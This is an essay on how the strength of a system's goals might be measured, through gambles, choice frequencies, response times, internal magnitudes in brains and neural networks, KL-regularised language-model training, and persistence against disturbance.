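Choices between gambles can be used to compare distances on a utility scale without any exchanges. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x. On the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, u(w) + u(z) is then greater than u(y) + u(x), so u(w) − u(x) is greater than u(y) − u(z). It may not follow that the person prefers w to x more strongly than y to z.

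Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned against this conclusion in 1957. In Baccelli and Mongin's restatement of their argument, the step from sums to differences is only algebra, and the meaning of the numbers depends on the axioms behind them. Those axioms concern how gambles are ranked, not whether one preference is stronger than another. Utilities obtained from gambles may therefore reflect a system's attitude to risk as well as how much it wants each prize.

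For example, suppose that the animal's sure exchanges give strengths of 0 for nothing, 25 for water and 100 for food, and that its utilities for gambling are the square roots of those strengths.

| | Nothing | Water | Food | Upper step divided by lower step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength from exchanges | 0 | 25 | 100 | 3 |
| Utility from gambles | 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

An even chance of food or nothing has an expected utility of 5, so the animal finds it as good as water for certain. An observer who saw only its gambles would put water halfway between nothing and food, but one who saw its exchanges would put it only a quarter of the way up. Another animal, with strengths of 0, 50 and 100 and no aversion to risk, would take the same gambles. An observer could not tell the two animals apart from any number of further gambles, but could from a single comparison of sure steps.

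Bouyssou and Vansnick assume that for every gamble there is a sure outcome that the system finds equally good. They prove that the two scales then agree, apart from their zero and unit, if and only if every sure outcome that is as good as an even gamble between two others lies halfway between those two in strength. This condition is an extra assumption, so both scales can exist without agreeing, contrary to what Allais had argued. The animal doesn't meet the condition, since it finds water as good as the even gamble, but water lies well below the midpoint in strength.

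It is less obvious whether a system *ought* to satisfy the assumption. Rakesh Sarin's *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* (1982) derives the agreement from the condition that the size of an improvement in one state of the world should not depend on what the system would get in the other states. Suppose the prize for heads in a coin toss changes from nothing to food. If tails gives nothing, the change turns a certainty of nothing into an even chance of food, and the animal moves from 0 to 25. If tails gives food, the same change turns an even chance of food into a certainty of food, and the animal moves from 25 to 100. Sarin's condition requires the two improvements to be equal, so each would have to be 50, which puts the even chance at the midpoint.

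The condition has some appeal, because only the prize for heads changes in both cases. But the change removes all the risk in one case and introduces it in the other, so an animal that dislikes uncertainty has a reason to treat the two differently. To allow for this, James Dyer and Sarin proposed measuring a pure attitude to risk by the curve that turns strengths into gambling utilities. In the example, that curve is the square root.

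Experimenters have estimated both scales for the same people, for instance by asking them to rate outcomes or to name one halfway between two others. Most of the studies that Bouyssou and Vansnick review found large differences between a person's two scales, and people asked about the gap tended to attribute it to the risk itself. These results seem to be good evidence that Luce and Raiffa were right, but some of the gap may come from how the experimenters asked. One of the studies, by Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville, found differences of similar size between two gambling scales obtained by different procedures. Bouyssou and Vansnick suspect that such procedures partly construct a person's preferences.

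Suppes had already run into practical trouble using gambles. He did not want to assume that people treat a stated probability of one half as one half, so he needed an event on which they were equally willing to bet either way. With Donald Davidson and Sidney Siegel, he found that people seemed to care whether a coin landed heads or tails and whether a die came up odd or even. The experimenters ended up having people bet small sums on a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces. The results did not settle whether people maximise expected utility. Even a clear success would have measured gambling utilities, whose unit is the gap between two chosen prizes, without determining the curve that links those utilities to strength.

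### How often a system chooses each option

People who face the same two options repeatedly often don't choose the same one every time. This choice noise can be informative, because people tend to choose the better option more reliably when it is better by a wide margin. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee found this for gambles in 1951. They estimated utilities from bets that people took about half the time. In the remaining choices, people picked the higher-utility option more often when the difference in utility was larger. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, consider the corresponding finding for sounds and lights perhaps one of the most robust in psychology.

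The most common formula for this relationship is the logit. The probability of choosing A over B is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

The inverse temperature β, which also appears in methods that infer the goals of artificial agents, sets how sharply the probability of choosing A over B responds to the difference in their utilities. If one system has a β of 1 and a utility difference of 2, it chooses A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88 per cent. A second system with a β of 2 and a difference of 1 has the same probability of choosing A, because the product is still 2. The first system prefers A to B by twice as much as the second but is half as sensitive to the difference, so they can't be told apart however many times the choice is repeated.

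Choice frequencies can still give the ratio of two distances if β stays constant. Suppose someone chooses A over B on 73 per cent of occasions and B over C on 88 per cent. The formula gives about 1 and 2 for the product of β and distance, so the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. It also predicts a product of about 3 for A against C, so the person should choose A over C about 95 per cent of the time, which an observer can check.

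The unit of distance here is the amount of noise in a system's choices, so the method works only for systems that sometimes choose the worse option. A perfectly consistent system always chooses the better option, however small the difference. Its choice frequencies are therefore all 0 or 100 per cent, and an observer cannot recover any distances from them.

It can also fail for systems that do. In a letter to Luce, the statistician Leonard Savage described a boy who wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, and also between the pony and a better bicycle, but who never hesitates to take the better bicycle over the ordinary one. Suppose he takes the pony over the ordinary bicycle, and the better bicycle over the pony, 52 per cent of the time each. By the logit formula, he should take the better bicycle over the ordinary one only about 54 per cent of the time, but he always does. The bicycles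 are easy to compare because one is an improved version of the other, while a pony differs from both in many ways. His consistency therefore reflects how easy the comparison is more than how far apart the bicycles are.

Baccelli and Mongin have a more general objection. Researchers developed theories of random choice for people who have no stable ranking, or who make mistakes in acting on one. Baccelli and Mongin argue that it would be strange to credit such people with an orderly ranking of the differences between their preferences. This seems too strong for people who merely make mistakes, since their preferences may still be stable. But the axioms of random choice don't mention preference differences any more than the axioms about gambles do, so interpreting them in terms of preference differences needs a separate defence.

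### Scale and taste in human choices

Researchers who study travel and shopping have met the problem with β in practice. They estimate how much each feature of an option, such as its price, contributes to its utility, and call these contributions tastes. They call β the scale parameter. Suppose that for one group of commuters, each minute of travel lowers utility by 0.10 and each pound of fare lowers it by 0.50. For a second group, the figures are 0.05 and 0.25. If two buses charge the same fare but one is ten minutes faster, the first group takes the faster bus 73 per cent of the time and the second group takes it 62 per cent of the time.

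The second group may care half as much about both time and money, or it may care just as much and choose more noisily. Hess and Rose explain in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the usual model contains only the product of scale and taste, so it cannot separate the two. Researchers often say they set the scale to one, which means they estimate the product. Under either explanation, both groups trade money for time at the same rate, paying 20 pence to save a minute.

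Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere argued in 1993 that before concluding that two groups have different tastes, a researcher should check whether all of their estimates differ by a single common factor. A difference in scale alone would produce that pattern. Hess and Rose cite this paper among studies that tie scale to something measured about the person or the choice. They do not direct their criticism at such studies, but they warn that differences in taste can still affect the estimated scale.

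Some newer models let both scale and taste vary at random from person to person and are said to separate the two. A person with a high scale responds more to every feature, so differences in scale make the responses rise and fall together. But tastes can also be correlated for other reasons. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, use the example of incentives to buy efficient appliances. People who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans, while people who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation. If the overall correlation between the two responses is 0.3, the choices do not show how much of it comes from scale. A model that allows only for scale will attribute the whole correlation to it.

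Hess and Train also make clear that much of the "noise" may come from the researcher's ignorance, since choices look random when they depend on things the model leaves out. If a commuter takes whichever bus her friend is on, a researcher who doesn't know about the friend will find her choices noisy and think she cares little about time or money. Her low scale doesn't show how much she wants to get to work. Choices alone give distances in units of noise, without showing how large that unit is. Additional measurements can help, and Hess and Rose think that separate estimates should be possible when another part of the model provides independent information about scale.

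Choice frequencies may not even show which option a system prefers. Suppose a person's utility for x is 1 higher than for y on six days out of ten, and 3 lower on the other four. The person chooses x 60 per cent of the time, although the utility of y is higher by 0.6 on average. The logit formula assumes that noise is not lopsided in this way. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give a realistic case in which someone chooses between one unit of money for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 units. The person's attitude to risk varies evenly within a certain range, and they choose the sure unit 60 per cent of the time, although the gamble has a slightly higher average utility.

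### How long a choice takes

A person who slightly prefers x to the alternative may take longer to choose it than a person who strongly prefers it. Psychologists have found that people take longer over hard comparisons than easy ones, whether they are judging which of two numbers is larger or which of two colours they like more. People thus spend the most time on choices where they have the least to gain, which is a little paradoxical but makes sense if they need that time to find out which option is better.

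The drift-diffusion model describes one way in which this could happen. The system keeps a running tally that starts at zero. The tally drifts toward A at an average rate v, which is larger when A is better than B by more, while random disturbances of size s push it up and down. The system chooses A if the tally reaches a threshold a, and B if it reaches −a. The probability of choosing A is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²)),

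and the average time to a decision is (a/v) × tanh(av/s²), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1 as the number in brackets grows. The formula for the probability is the logit again, with 2av/s² in place of the utility difference multiplied by β.

| | Drift, v | Threshold, a | Noise, s | Chooses A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
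| Drift doubled | 2 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 seconds |
| Threshold doubled | 1 | 2 | 1 | 98% | 1.93 seconds |
| All three doubled | 2 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |

Someone who chooses A over B 98 per cent of the time may want A much more, or may be careful and wait for a clearer tally before choosing. Decision times distinguish the two cases, because the careful person takes four times as long to choose. This improves on the logit model, in which caution would have looked like a stronger preference or a higher β.

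Doubling the drift, the threshold and the noise together leaves accuracy and the entire spread of response times unchanged, because every movement of the tally is twice as large but the tally has twice the distance to cover. Researchers therefore have to fix one of the three by convention, and if they fix the noise, they measure drift relative to it. They still need a rule that connects drift to utility. If drift is proportional to the utility difference and the noise is constant, a pair with twice the drift is twice as far apart in utility. The factor that converts utility into drift remains unknown, and it could change with attention or fatigue.

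Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ask what response times reveal without such a detailed model. They assume that utilities vary from one occasion to the next, and that a larger difference on an occasion, in either direction, produces a faster choice. They do not assume anything further about the shape of that relationship, apart from some technical conditions, or about the shape of the noise. Let p be the probability of choosing x over y, and let F(x) and F(y) be the proportions of x-choices and y-choices that the system has made by time t. If

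pF(x) ≥ (1 − p)F(y)

at every t, then x has at least as high an average utility as y. In other words, among all the occasions on which the system decided within any given time, it chose x at least as often as y.

The proof relies on larger utility differences producing faster choices. The choices made by time t are those with a utility difference above some size, so the condition means that differences of at least that size favour x at least as often as y. If this holds for every size, the average difference cannot favour y. Suppose a person picks x 60 times and y 40 times out of 100 choices. If they have picked x 20 times and y 10 times within one second, and x is also ahead at every other time limit, they prefer x. If they have instead picked x 10 times and y 30 times within one second, the condition fails. It would fail in this way for the person whose utility for y was 3 higher on four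 days out of ten, because those large differences would produce fast choices of y.

If the condition fails, that does not show that the person prefers y. For that, y would have to be ahead at every time limit, which is impossible if the person picks x more often overall. The method can therefore only confirm the majority choice or be inconclusive. It still avoids the mistake an observer would make by assuming symmetric noise when the noise is lopsided. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that the method gives the right ranking for all data from drift-diffusion models with constant or shrinking thresholds.

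Comparing distances requires a stronger assumption, that the noise is symmetric. Response times can then show which of two utility differences is larger. Suppose someone chooses coffee over tea 60 per cent of the time and coffee over milk 80 per cent of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the times to compare are the (1 − p)/p percentiles of the response times for choosing coffee, where p is the proportion of choices in which coffee is chosen from that pair. This is the 67th percentile against tea (0.4/0.6) and the 25th against milk (0.2/0.8). If these times are 2 seconds for tea and 0.9 seconds for milk, the shorter time for milk means that coffee is further above milk than above tea. The person therefore prefers tea to milk, even if they have never chosen between the two.

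These percentiles work if the noise is symmetric. When coffee is better than tea by d on average, a difference above 2d is then as likely as one below zero, which has probability 1 − p. The fastest (1 − p)/p of the coffee choices are therefore those with a difference above 2d, and the slowest of them takes as long as a choice where the difference is exactly 2d. A shorter time means a larger d. Averages or medians would not work, because the spread of times depends on the noise in each pair.

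The times do not show how much larger one distance is than the other. If response time is inversely proportional to the utility difference, times of 2 and 0.9 seconds mean that coffee is 2.2 times as far above milk as above tea. If it is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, the ratio is only 1.5. The method does not specify how response time depends on the utility difference, so it recovers only the order of the distances. By also assuming that the noise has the same shape for every pair, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can predict exactly how often the person would choose tea over milk.

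The 2018 version of their paper proves these results mathematically but does not test them experimentally. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2024) later used response times to infer preferences from two sets of risky choices, and found that this predicted new choices better than standard methods that assume a particular formula for utility. Their result supports using response times to rank options, but better predictions of choices do not by themselves confirm the distances. In *Revealed Indifference*, Arkady Konovalov and Ian Krajbich also infer preferences from response times. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues class this approach with models that assume a specific distribution of errors. Such models can give more detailed estimates, but the estimates depend on that assumption.

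### Easy choices between similar options

These methods do not all measure the same distance, because a pair of options that is further apart by exchanges may not produce more consistent or faster choices. Someone offered either £5 or £5.10 will take the larger sum every time, almost without thinking. The same person may hesitate between two holidays and choose one of them only 60 per cent of the time, but still be willing to pay £20 to change a booking from the other. Judged by frequency and speed, the two sums are further apart than the holidays, although the person would give up at most 10 pence for the larger sum.

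A defender of distances can reply that the noise differs between the pairs. The sums differ in only one respect, so the person has little to be uncertain about, while the holidays differ in many. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues allow the noise to vary from pair to pair for similar reasons. But choice frequencies measure distance in units of noise, so if the noise varies, the distances for money and holidays are in different units. The speed of the choice between sums is also misleading, because the method assumes that a fast choice comes from a large difference in utility.

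Gerasimou lists several kinds of data that could define how strongly someone prefers one option to another, including ratings, payments, choice frequencies, response times, effort and brain activity. His theory can represent any of these as an order of strengths, as long as the order is consistent. Different kinds of data can still produce different orders. For the two holidays and the two sums of money, payments and response times give opposite orders, and each order could be consistent on its own.

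A defender of the distance view could respond by treating sure exchanges as basic and using frequency and time only for pairs that are about equally hard to compare. This is probably the best version of the view, since exchanges depend on how much an improvement matters to a person, not on how easily the person notices it. It is close to the exchange-rate view, but a defender of distances uses exchanges to find equal steps and then claims that the steps add up to a quantity that the exchanges themselves do not measure.

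## Strength as a magnitude inside the system

Realists about goal strength agree with defenders of the distance view that a quantity underlies a system's exchanges. They add that this quantity, strength, is the size of a state inside the system, and that this size helps cause the system's choices. What the system will give up for the goal, and how consistently and quickly it chooses, would all be effects of strength.

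### A power to cause action

The main argument for realism is that a desire can apparently have a certain strength without ever affecting what anyone does. Suppose a nurse wants to phone her brother and tidy the kitchen after every night shift, but her desire to sleep is always stronger. She never does either, yet her desire to phone him may be much stronger than her desire to tidy.

Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, points out that a desire can lose to a stronger one and still have some strength. He takes a more extreme case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which lightning strikes a man and leaves him permanently unable even to try to act. Even so, one of the man's desires seems to have been stronger than another at that moment.

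Someone who equates strength with an exchange rate can answer, as in the case of Marty and the hurricane, that the man *would* have acted on one desire if the lightning had missed him. Realists can accept this and ask what makes it true. A glass is fragile because of how its atoms are bonded, and presumably some feature of the man's brain determines what he would have done in the same way. Realists identify the strength of his desire with that feature, or with its power to produce action.

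Mele's account in *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy* (2013) is of this kind. He takes strength to be a desire's power to cause action, which he distinguishes from how intense the desire feels. He describes a psychiatrist who feels an intense urge to sleep with a patient. Her desire to refrain comes with little feeling, but it may still be stronger.

A desire's power to cause action is also different from how often it does so. *Desire* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) gives the usual definition, in which the stronger of two desires is the one the agent is disposed to act on when all else is equal and the agent believes that only one can be satisfied. But all else may not be equal, and Mele is open to the idea that the mechanisms leading from desires to attempts are biased, so that the agent sometimes acts on the weaker desire.

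It is hard to establish that this ever happens. The philosopher Chandra Sripada argues, using evidence from exposure therapy, that willpower can block a desire that remains the person's strongest. After a dozen sessions, a man with a severe fear of heights climbs down the fire escape of a tall building in a harness. His distress may rise above 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Sripada concludes that throughout the climb his strongest desire is to withdraw.

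Mele replies that the therapy may have changed what the man most wants. Patients learn not to mistake physical signs of fear for signs of danger, so a high distress score is weak evidence of how strongly they are motivated to flee. He imagines two people disagreeing about the man's next step. One gives his motivation to take it a strength of 51 and his motivation not to take it 49, while the other reverses the numbers. The distress scores don't show which of them is right.

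On Sripada's account, willpower makes up the difference between 49 and 51, so both accounts predict that the man takes the step. A more precise distress scale would therefore not help much in choosing between them. An observer would have to detect the willpower separately from the desires.

The man's own opinion would not settle the matter either, because people have no direct access to the causal power of their desires. Mele cites a study by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues in which people rated some of their everyday desires as "irresistible". People acted on 71 per cent of the desires they made no effort to resist, and resisted 74 per cent of those they tried to resist. A lack of opportunity might explain why they didn't act on some of the desires in the first group. It is harder to explain how they resisted so many in the second group if their ratings measured causal power.

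### The size of a reward

Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, also regard desires as brain states, but they consider impulses to act a common effect of desire, like feelings and changes in attention and learning, and don't define desire by its power to cause action. On their theory, to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward. Thinking of it or perceiving it then helps produce the brain signals that drive reward-based learning, in which an animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. A stronger desire makes its object a larger reward.

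The argument for this theory comes partly from neuroscience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder holds that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the one common cause of the things people associate with desire, including action, pleasure and some kinds of attention. Since the output of this system is a form of unconscious learning, he concludes that desires are mechanisms of that learning. Carolyn Morillo had earlier identified pleasure with the activity of the same system. Rats can apparently still enjoy tastes after losing their reward systems, which is some evidence against her view.

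The theory also explains why the signs of a desire can vary when the desire itself doesn't seem to. A father may do less for his daughter's welfare when he is sleepy or in low spirits, or when the benefit to her is a month away. But his desire for her to do well doesn't seem to weaken each time he gets tired. If action is only one effect of the desire, the desire can stay equally strong while tiredness weakens its effect on what he does.

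Because the theory separates desire from action, it allows for some strange desires. A creature that could neither move nor feel could still want sunny days, provided that it could represent them and learn in the right way. Burdman adds that the theory seems to imply that nobody ever consciously experiences a desire. He accepts that people who call a desire strong may sometimes mean its power to shape learning, but he denies that this is all they ever mean.

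### Desires that motivate too much or too little

If a desire's effect on action can change while its strength stays the same, a person may sometimes act on a desire that is not their strongest. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, argues that people do sometimes act on a weaker desire. He rejects what he calls proportionalism, the view that desires always motivate in proportion to their strength.

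His argument starts from theories on which a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled, with stronger desires counting for more. The philosopher Mark Overvold objected that such theories make self-sacrifice impossible. He described a father who kills himself so that his life insurance will pay for his children's education. If people always act on their strongest desire on balance, these theories imply that the father's death is the best available outcome for him, which is hard to believe.

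Mariqueo-Russell's solution is that in many such cases an altruistic desire motivates a person more than its strength warrants, so acting on it frustrates their stronger desires. He thinks severe depression often does harm in a different way, by leaving people's desires in place but suppressing their motivation to fulfil them.

Suppose the father's desire to live has a strength of 10, but only half of it reaches the mechanism that produces action, while his desire to educate his children has a strength of 6 and all of it does. The desires then motivate him with forces of 5 and 6, so he acts on the desire to educate his children, even though it is weaker. A father whose desires had strengths of 5 and 6, both fully transmitted, would make the same choice. Choices show only the product of a desire's strength and the fraction transmitted, just as choice frequencies show only the product of utility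 distance and inverse temperature.

The argument therefore needs evidence about strength that does not come from motivation. The father's case doesn't provide it, because the harm has another explanation. The philosopher Chris Heathwood points out that a person who dies loses the fulfilment of all the desires they would have had later. This would make the father's death bad for him even if he acted on his strongest present desire. Mariqueo-Russell replies that not all self-sacrifice involves a loss of this kind.

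Depression is a better case for him. Suppose a depressed woman says she wants to see her friends and is upset at missing them, but can't bring herself to phone. She might be wrong about what she wants, but what she says and feels is some evidence of her desire, apart from whether she acts on it.

### Whether one number is enough

On the views described so far, each desire has a single strength, even if something else also affects what it does. Joshua Gert has suggested that the capacity of many desires to motivate may be better described by two values, neither of which is strength. He does not base this on vagueness or on the difficulty of finding out how strong a desire is.

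A desire could have two values, one for how much resistance it can overcome and one for how much resistance it puts up against rival desires. It can defeat a rival if its first value is greater than the rival's second. For example, someone would like to help a neighbour move house, though they haven't promised to, and also has a ticket for a concert on the same day.

| Desire | Resistance it can overcome | Resistance it puts up |
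|---|---|---|
| Help the neighbour | 8 | 3 |
| Go to the concert | 5 | 5 |
| Go to the concert with a better seat | 6 | 6 |

If the desire to go to a concert has a magnitude of 5, the desire to help a neighbour can outweigh it at 8 but not at 3. Helping a neighbour can seem worth giving up a lot for, yet people may still readily set it aside.

Neither desire is stronger, and they are not equally strong either. The desire for a better seat always beats the desire for an ordinary one, so if the desire to help were as strong as the desire for the ordinary seat, it would always lose to the desire for the better one. But it can win, because 8 is greater than 6. The boy who wavered between a pony and either of two bicycles showed the same pattern.

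A defender of a single strength might say that some further fact, such as how tired the neighbour looked, decides the matter on the day by changing the strength of one of the desires. That may well be true, but each desire would then have a different strength on each occasion, and the two values would be a more useful summary of what the person tends to do.

Burdman thinks that even two values are too few. He argues that people assess the strength of a desire by how intensely they feel it, how they value its object, how much it motivates them, how long it persists and how often it recurs. He doesn't consider any of these dimensions more fundamental than the others, although one may be more useful for a particular purpose. His main evidence is that they come apart:

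- A father wants to see his daughter again more than almost anything, but feels little while he is working and confident that he will see her. If he came to doubt it, he would be desperate.
- Someone badly wants a war to stop and keeps thinking about it, but is sure that nothing they do will make a difference and so has no inclination to act.
- A pregnant woman who doesn't usually like strawberries has a sudden, powerful craving for them, which is not part of any lasting tendency to want them.
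- People with addictions rarely rate their cravings near the top of the scale and can typically resist each one, but the cravings keep coming back.

Some of these cases don't count against a single internal magnitude. In the daughter's case, the change is in the father's belief about his chances of seeing her. Smokers similarly report stronger cravings when they expect to be able to smoke soon. The person who wants the war to stop is like a system with no chance of success (p = 0) in the model of repeated attempts, which makes no attempts however large V is. In these cases, one quantity could produce all the usual signs of desire, with beliefs determining which signs appear. Burdman allows for such causal links, since he claims only that the dimensions are distinct concepts.

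A realist has more trouble explaining the strawberries and the cravings this way. Suppose one desire reaches a strength of 9 once a day and another a strength of 3 forty times a day. The first is three times as strong at its peak, but the second has the larger daily total, 120 to 9. Someone planning how to get through the next five minutes has reason to care about the peak, and someone planning to give up a drug has reason to care about the total. Without a purpose like these, it is hard to see what could make either measure the true strength of the desire.

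### Looking for a unit inside a network

If strength is a magnitude inside a system, it should in principle be measurable by inspecting the system's internals. Nobody can yet do this with a whole brain, but engineers can inspect every number in an artificial neural network. Many networks are built from rectified linear units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

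Suppose a unit in a network favours choosing food. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number k makes its activity k times as large. If an engineer also divides its outgoing weights by k, the unit's effect on the rest of the network stays the same.

| | Incoming weight | Activity | Outgoing weight | Push toward food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Rescaled, k = 10 | 20 | 60 | 0.05 | 3 |

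The two networks give the same output for every possible input, yet if the unit's activity were the strength of the goal, the rescaled network's goal of getting food would be ten times as strong. This is a more serious problem for realists than the system with V and c doubled, where they could still hope that looking inside the system would reveal the true numbers. Here the observer has seen everything inside, and the size of the signal still depends on an arbitrary choice.

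A realist might suggest intervening on the unit to measure its strength. Interventions can show that a signal affects choice and by how much, which observation alone may not. But the useful result is the size of that effect, which the unit's activity doesn't give without the outgoing weight. If an experimenter sets the activity to 12 in both networks, the push toward food becomes 6 in the original and only 0.6 in the rescaled one, because 12 is twice the normal level in the original and a fifth of it in the rescaled one. If the experimenter instead doubles the existing activity, the push becomes 6 in both.

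The two networks may also learn differently. Let a unit with an active input of 1 have incoming weight w and outgoing weight v, so that its contribution to the output is wv. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would affect the output. For w that effect is v, and for v it is w. A small training step therefore changes the output in proportion to

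w² + v².

If both weights are 1, the sum of their squares is 2. With k = 10, the weights become 10 and 0.1 and the sum is 100.01, so the same training signal changes the output about 50 times as much. The two networks currently behave identically, but this difference between them is real, and anyone who claims that a system's present behaviour captures every fact about it has to account for it.

However, the speed of learning doesn't track the size of the signal, so it doesn't provide a measure of strength. With k = 0.1 the weights are 0.1 and 10, and the sum of their squares is 100.01, the same as with k = 10. The unit therefore changes equally quickly whether its activity is ten times the original or a tenth of it.

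### Reward, penalty and range

The size of a reward has a similar problem, which matters for Arpaly and Schroeder's theory. In a simple model of reward learning, an animal's expectation moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the reward it receives after each trial. If the fraction is a tenth, the reward is 10 and the animal starts by expecting nothing, its expectation rises to 1, then to 1.9, and so on toward 10. If the reward is 20, the expectation is twice as high at every stage. But if the animal chooses by the logit formula and its inverse temperature is halved, its choice probabilities are exactly the same on every trial.

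Engineers build the same trade-off into some methods of training language models. They reward the model for good responses and penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. A policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability. If π is the new policy, π₀ the reference, r(y) the reward for response y and λ the weight of the penalty, training aims to maximise the average over the new policy's responses of

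r(y) − λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The policy with the highest score gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ).

To see why, let π* be this policy and Z the sum of the expression over all responses, so that π*(y) is the expression divided by Z. Then r(y) equals λ ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z. Substituting this into the score gives λ ln Z minus λ times the average of ln(π(y)/π*(y)). That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match. The score is therefore highest when π equals π*.

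The result depends only on the ratio of reward to penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equal probability. If the reward for A is 2 higher and λ is 1, the best policy chooses A about 88 per cent of the time, as it does if the reward is 4 higher and λ is 2. Adding 100 to both rewards also changes nothing, because it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels out. The trained model may therefore retain no trace of how large its rewards were, except relative to the penalty.

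An observer who sees only the finished policy can't recover even that ratio without knowing the reference policy. If the reference policy chose A only 10 per cent of the time, a reward advantage of 2 for A, with λ at 1, would raise this to about 45 per cent. The model would still choose B more often, even though training rewarded A more. These results describe the best possible policy, which real training only approximates.

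Brains seem to rescale their signals too. In 2009 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa reported that when monkeys choose between juices, neurons in their orbitofrontal cortex adapt to the range of values on offer. The neurons' firing rate changed roughly in proportion to value, but the same increase in value changed it less when the range was wide.

Suppose such a neuron can add up to 10 spikes per second to its resting rate. If offers run from 0 to 2 units of value, each unit adds 5 spikes per second. If they run from 0 to 10, each unit adds only 1 spike per second. Five extra spikes per second then mean a value of 1 in the first setting and 5 in the second.

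Adjusting its scale to the setting helps a neuron use its limited range of firing, because with a fixed scale it would barely distinguish between small rewards. But it means that nobody can read the strength of a want from the firing rate alone. The same problem arises within the brain. If one neuron tracked a juice with the narrow range and another tracked a different juice with the wide range, a mechanism that only compared their firing would treat 1 unit of value from one juice as equal to 5 from the other. The brain has to correct for the difference in range somewhere to choose well.

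### A magnitude and what reads it

Realists can reply that none of this makes strength unreal. Nobody doubts that objects have lengths, even though the number for a length depends on how we choose to represent it. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* shows that even the rule for combining lengths is partly a matter of choice. We normally add them, so rods of 2 and 3 metres laid end to end make 5 metres. But we could instead represent a length of *n* metres by 10 to the power *n*, and multiply. The rods would then have the values 100 and 1,000, and their product, 100,000, would represent 5 metres.

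Any law that involves length then has to change too. Under Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance it stretches. A spring at rest has stretched by 0 metres, which the new system represents as 1, so the old equation would wrongly assign a force to a spring that nobody is pulling. Rewriting the equation for the new numbers fixes this without changing how the spring behaves.

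*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* applies this lesson mainly to degrees of belief, but it also fits the network. Multiplying the unit's activity by ten is like changing the numbers for length, and dividing the outgoing weight by ten is like rewriting the law to match. On this reading, the two networks contain the same magnitude in different formats. The magnitude is real and causes choices, but its number has meaning only relative to the mechanism that uses it.

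The reply creates a problem for realists who wanted strength to be more than what choices reveal. The same work argues that if two utility functions differ only by a positive affine transformation, and everything else stays fixed, they play the same role and there is no reason to think they represent different things. The system with V and c doubled would then be the original system described in different numbers. In that case, at least, realists have to agree with those who say there is no further fact about strength.

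Realism still makes a difference in other cases, because different mechanisms can produce the same choices. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the example of two agents with identical preferences. One has ordinary degrees of belief and is neutral about risk, while the other has different degrees of belief and an attitude to risk that exactly compensates for the difference. On the usual interpretation, the two agents have different psychologies, because beliefs and attitudes to risk could vary independently.

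The same reasoning applies to the father who sacrifices himself. If his brain handles the strength of a desire separately from its transmission into action, then a father with desires of strength 10 and 6, who loses half of the 10 in transmission, really differs from a father with desires of strength 5 and 6 who loses nothing. Restoring the lost transmission would change what the first father does but not what the second does. If nothing in the brain corresponds to this division, the two descriptions are different ways of writing down the same motivation.

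The same state might also affect choice, learning and feeling through separate connections. Doubling the strength of the connection to choice would double the state's influence on what the system does without changing its influence on learning. A realist could say that the desire is still one state of one size. But measuring how strongly the system wants its goal by its choices would then give a different result from measuring it by its learning, and the size of the state would not show which measure to prefer.

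## Strength as persistence against disturbance

On the persistence view, wanting something more just means being harder to divert from it. If one dog following a rabbit's scent ignores a whistle, a thrown stick and a bramble hedge, while another turns back at the first whistle, the first dog wants the rabbit more. The view seems to avoid the realist's problem of finding the right state inside the dog and deciding which of its effects to measure, because an observer only has to disturb the dog and watch what it does next.

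### Persistence and plasticity

The idea comes from attempts to explain what makes behaviour goal-directed. From the 1940s, philosophers looked for an account that covered falcons, kidneys and heat-seeking missiles without mentioning minds or intentions. Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel developed two well-known versions. Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) summarises this tradition in two conditions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise keep it from the outcome. A falcon is plastic because it can reach prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it adjusts its flight when the prey moves.

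These conditions determine whether a system has a goal, not how strongly it holds one, but persistence could come in degrees. A heating system that keeps a house at 20 degrees when it is −20 outside copes with a wider range of disturbances than one that fails at −5. But it may simply have a bigger boiler, so persistence depends partly on ability.

Both conditions also rely on the system's successes, so they are hard to apply when it fails. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching doesn't show that the cat is after a mouse and not a bird. Tugby argues that the obvious ways of defining the goal by what the cat would do, such as chase a mouse if one came out, either face counterexamples or become empty. An observer therefore has to know what the goal is before measuring how firmly a system holds it.

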